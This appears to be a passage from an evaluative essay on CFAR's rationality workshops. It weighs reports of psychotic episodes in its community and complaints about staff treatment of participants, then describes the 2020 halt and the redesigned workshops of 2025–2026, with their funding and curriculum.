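She infers that the environment contributed to her illness. During the episode she believed that she could destroy the world with subtle movements of her mind. She connected this belief with having spent more than a year among people who encouraged her to think that a blog post might have terrible consequences. The environment could well have shaped what she feared without making her ill. She also describes the drugs, lost sleep and increasing isolation, and we cannot tell from one person's history what would have happened without any one of these factors.

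The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that most, and perhaps all, of the people who became psychotic had belonged to groups hostile to MIRI and CFAR, and that her account was missing this important point. One of these groups had formed around a former head of MIRI, and Alexander said its members encouraged one another to distrust both organisations and to take a lot of drugs. He admitted that he did not have hard evidence for every point.

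Taylor answered Alexander that December in *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021). Her first post had been above 200 points before his comment and had since fallen to 61, while his comment had 382. The votes show that readers found Alexander more convincing, but most of them had no independent knowledge of what had happened. Alexander may have been right about the main cause, but he also thought the hostile group had found its members in MIRI and CFAR's network. The workshops had helped build that network, though their staff could not control everyone in it.

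Someone writing as Taylor's former employer believed Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered. An anonymous commenter made broader accusations about CFAR, and a former colleague answered that several were flatly false and many others distorted something real. People also disagreed about the comparison with Leverage. One commenter guessed that an ordinary American would be at least ten times more horrified by watching a member of Leverage's psychology team in its worst years than by watching somebody at MIRI or CFAR.

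Taylor did not regret choosing MIRI over Google or academia, a choice CFAR had counted in its own favour. But her breakdown came about four months after the survey behind CFAR's 2017 Impact Report, which had no way to record harm in any case. Someone reading only CFAR's case study would therefore think that things had gone well for her.

### Harm at the workshops themselves

Taylor became ill nearly three years after her workshop, so her case is weak evidence about the immediate risk of attending one. Salamon wrote in the comments on *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* that she knew of two full manic or psychotic episodes during or shortly after a programme, among roughly 1,800 people who had attended programmes of at least four and a half days. That is about one in 900. Both people had shown milder signs before, and one had taken cannabis that another participant supplied.

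For comparison, Salamon knew of one episode among people whom CFAR had accepted but who had not yet attended, and two during or shortly after a workshop. People usually wait for a workshop far longer than they spend at it, so similar counts can reflect very different rates. If the wait averaged eight weeks and the period counted as "during or shortly after" lasted two, the weekly rate would be eight times as high around the workshop. With only three cases, however, chance alone would put at least two of them in that two-week period about one time in ten. She may also not have heard of every case.

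CFAR now advises people with a history of mania, hypomania or psychosis not to attend its workshops, or at least to speak to their psychiatrist first. It also asks participants not to bring recreational drugs. These precautions are sensible whether or not the workshops raise the risk of manic or psychotic episodes.

Sabien objected to how some staff treated participants. He wrote that certain people who worked at CFAR in both 2017 and 2025 had not reliably put participants' interests first, and that they sometimes had their own plans for a participant and did not always say so. He thought this had not been a problem for at least 95% of participants, but if it had affected the other 5%, that would be about 90 of 1,800 people.

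Sabien gave no examples, saying that unwelcome constraints kept him from being more specific. One reader complained that nobody can answer or fix a charge without details. But Sabien had worked at CFAR for three years and claimed to have observed the behaviour directly, so his warning deserves more weight than a rumour. Readers were almost evenly divided over it, with the score at −2 after 18 votes. Sabien pointed out that one would expect such a split if something harmed a few people and left most unaffected. Readers may also simply have disagreed about whom to trust, which would produce the same split.

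Salamon denied that she had neglected her duty to participants. She said she generally told people when she was considering them for AI safety. Another reader replied that people who disclose a conflict of interest are usually no less biased by it. Salamon also admitted that she had harmed some people with psychological conversations that did not suit them, though most of them were not participants in mainline workshops. Many of these people were desperate to be useful to AI safety, and some felt that their lives would not matter if they lost a job at CFAR or MIRI.

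A former member of the AIRCS staff knew of no participant whom the staff had exploited or treated badly. About a quarter of the programme was circling, and it could seem callous to have deep personal conversations with someone for several days and then decide fairly quickly, in a staff meeting, that the person was not good enough for MIRI. The staff discussed this problem at the time and, in the former member's opinion, handled it well. Arthur's account suggests that the process was less comfortable for a candidate.

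Benson-Tilsen, who had credited CFAR with improving his research, said the earlier events had often helped people, including him, but had also quite often damaged how people formed beliefs as a group. He said CFAR, and perhaps Salamon in particular, had not done enough to let newcomers help decide what the group thought it was doing. If he is right, someone could enjoy a workshop, learn useful techniques and still come away too ready to accept other people's opinions about AI.

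### The episodes of 2018 and 2019

In 2018, CFAR admitted serious failings in how it handled misconduct allegations against a member of its community, including a lack of focus on safety and insufficient institutional safeguards. When it advertised new workshops four years later, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that there was still little evidence of improvement. The episode shows that CFAR's safeguards were inadequate, but not how often people were harmed at its workshops. Salamon now tells participants not to assume that everyone they meet through CFAR is trustworthy.

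People later called Zizians protested at the alumni reunion in November 2019, but their protest is much weaker evidence about the workshops. It shows that a few people on the edge of the community had become very hostile to CFAR, but not that their complaints were justified or that attending a workshop had made them hostile.

### The halt in 2020 and the return

CFAR stopped its workshops when the pandemic began. In a reply to the question *How is it going with CFAR*, CFAR described the break as a sabbatical and said the staff had already planned a couple of months of it for that year. They were considering online workshops, mentoring by video, and helping other organisations.

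The pandemic stopped the workshops, but it doesn't explain why CFAR stayed mostly quiet until mid-2025. CFAR had just lost its main institutional funder. Salamon also had what she called an existential crisis in 2020. She had come to think that her work for CFAR and her recruiting for MIRI put too much effort into getting large numbers of people to line up behind the same story. For her, starting again would have meant returning to methods she no longer believed in.

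In autumn 2022, CFAR held four workshops of four and a half days each in the Czech Republic, its first mainline workshops in nearly three years. They were free, partly because they were experimental and partly because the organisers wanted participants to feel like collaborators, not customers. According to *2022 Czech Workshops* (Kingsley, 2025), John Steidley and Irena Kotíková organised them and combined classic classes with ideas that CFAR had been developing since 2020. Kingsley, who works for CFAR, considered the workshops successful, but they did not lead to a regular programme.

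The next trial grew out of a few classes that Kingsley had planned to teach at Arbor Summer Camp in June 2025. Other instructors joined in, Kingsley (2025) recalls in *June 2025 Experimental Mini-Workshop*, and the classes became a workshop of about three days. Participants spent meals and evenings with the roughly 300 other people at the camp. CFAR advertised the workshop as a beta test and told people not to expect much polish. The staff enjoyed it enough to plan full workshops for November 5–9 in California and January 21–25, 2026, near Austin, Texas.

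### What the new workshops change

The biggest change is in CFAR's stated purpose for the workshops. In the December 2025 post, Salamon wrote that CFAR does not plan its work around recruiting people to AI safety or persuading them to take better action on AI policy. She said her own motives were related to AI safety in complicated ways. She also wrote that in the past she had been frightened about AI all the time and had paid attention mainly to people who might do good safety research, donate, or help organise the community.

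This also changes where CFAR's funding can come from. Salamon wrote that a large majority of CFAR's donations from 2012 to 2020 came from people concerned about AI risk, who gave because it recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way. If CFAR cannot cover its costs without raising money on those grounds, she plans to close it. The earlier donors had given staff a reason to value a participant's career in AI safety above anything else the person might gain. Removing that reason is probably the new design's best answer to the criticism that recruitment distorted the teaching.

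Some participants may still go into AI safety. CFAR still depends on the rationalist community for many of its participants and donors, so some of the people at dinner will probably work on AI. But the staff should no longer need newcomers to agree with them.

All the instructors are now very part-time. Many staff used to work more than 60 hours a week, and Salamon compared the strain on them to life in a touring band. People with other jobs and friends should find it easier to disagree with her, leave, or decide that CFAR ought to shut down.

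The income-based price for the first two workshops ranged from $2,000 to $5,000. The old fee of $3,900, which CFAR introduced in 2012, would be about $5,500 in today's money, so even the highest earners paid less than that. CFAR lost about $28,400 on the November workshop and expected to lose about $130,600 on four workshops in 2026. At the end of 2025 it had about $129,000, enough for roughly four months, though it could sell the house in Bodega Bay if donors did not give.

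About two-thirds of the classes in CFAR's new workshops are carried over from the earlier ones, including goal factoring, trigger-action plans and double crux. *More details on CFAR's new workshops* explains that Internal Double Crux is no longer taught because Salamon thinks it often does harm. CFAR had already dropped it from mainline workshops shortly before the halt in workshops.

Most of the new material concerns what CFAR calls "who-ness", a loose term for a person's pride, energy and sense of directing their own life. In one class, participants notice the shortcuts they use to judge one another, then check their judgments by talking to the people they judged. In Questing, people take turns of about ten minutes as a "hero", who works on anything they like, and a "sidekick", who helps as directed. Letting participants choose what to work on is a sensible response to Benson-Tilsen's concern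 and to Salamon's own complaint that CFAR used to do things "to" its guests.

Salamon wrote that the problem of staff having too much power over participants "looks solved". Her evidence was that she had felt relaxed in November, that another instructor had liked the participants for the first time instead of feeling at war with them, and that Questing had done best in the exit survey. These are good signs about the mood of one workshop, but they are also the kind of evidence she had warned about in 2022, when she regretted keeping classes because staff and students liked them.

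She knows that CFAR still lacks an outside test. The September announcement listed three unsolved problems: what data to collect, how to avoid eroding the ordinary mental strengths people arrive with, and how to give participants enough contact with reality while they experiment on their minds. She contrasted the workshops with Burning Man, the desert festival, where people try out new identities but also have to repair complicated electronics without spare parts, and so soon discover whether their new state of mind helps them do it.

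CFAR's workshops also still resemble self-help. A participant in a 2018 workshop run jointly by MIRI and CFAR listed seven other programmes that help people remove emotional blocks, and asked how CFAR's approach differed. Salamon answered that she wanted to combine attention to feelings with careful reasoning about what is true, and that the other programmes seemed much weaker at the reasoning. CFAR has not tested whether its participants reason any better than people who attend those programmes.

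The residential format of four and a half days is almost unchanged. Salamon thinks strangers need about two days to start talking openly, so a shorter workshop would waste the effort. The workshops therefore keep the intensity and private vocabulary that bothered Jennifer Kahn, and have added the term "who-ness".

Sabien objected to particular people who would be teaching the curriculum, so no change to the curriculum itself can answer him. Salamon told potential donors about his warning in the fundraising post, and added that some old friends and colleagues also doubted that she should start again. She wrote that public criticism would once have made her panic, because she believed that many of her staff would lose heart if even a few people said they were doing it wrong.
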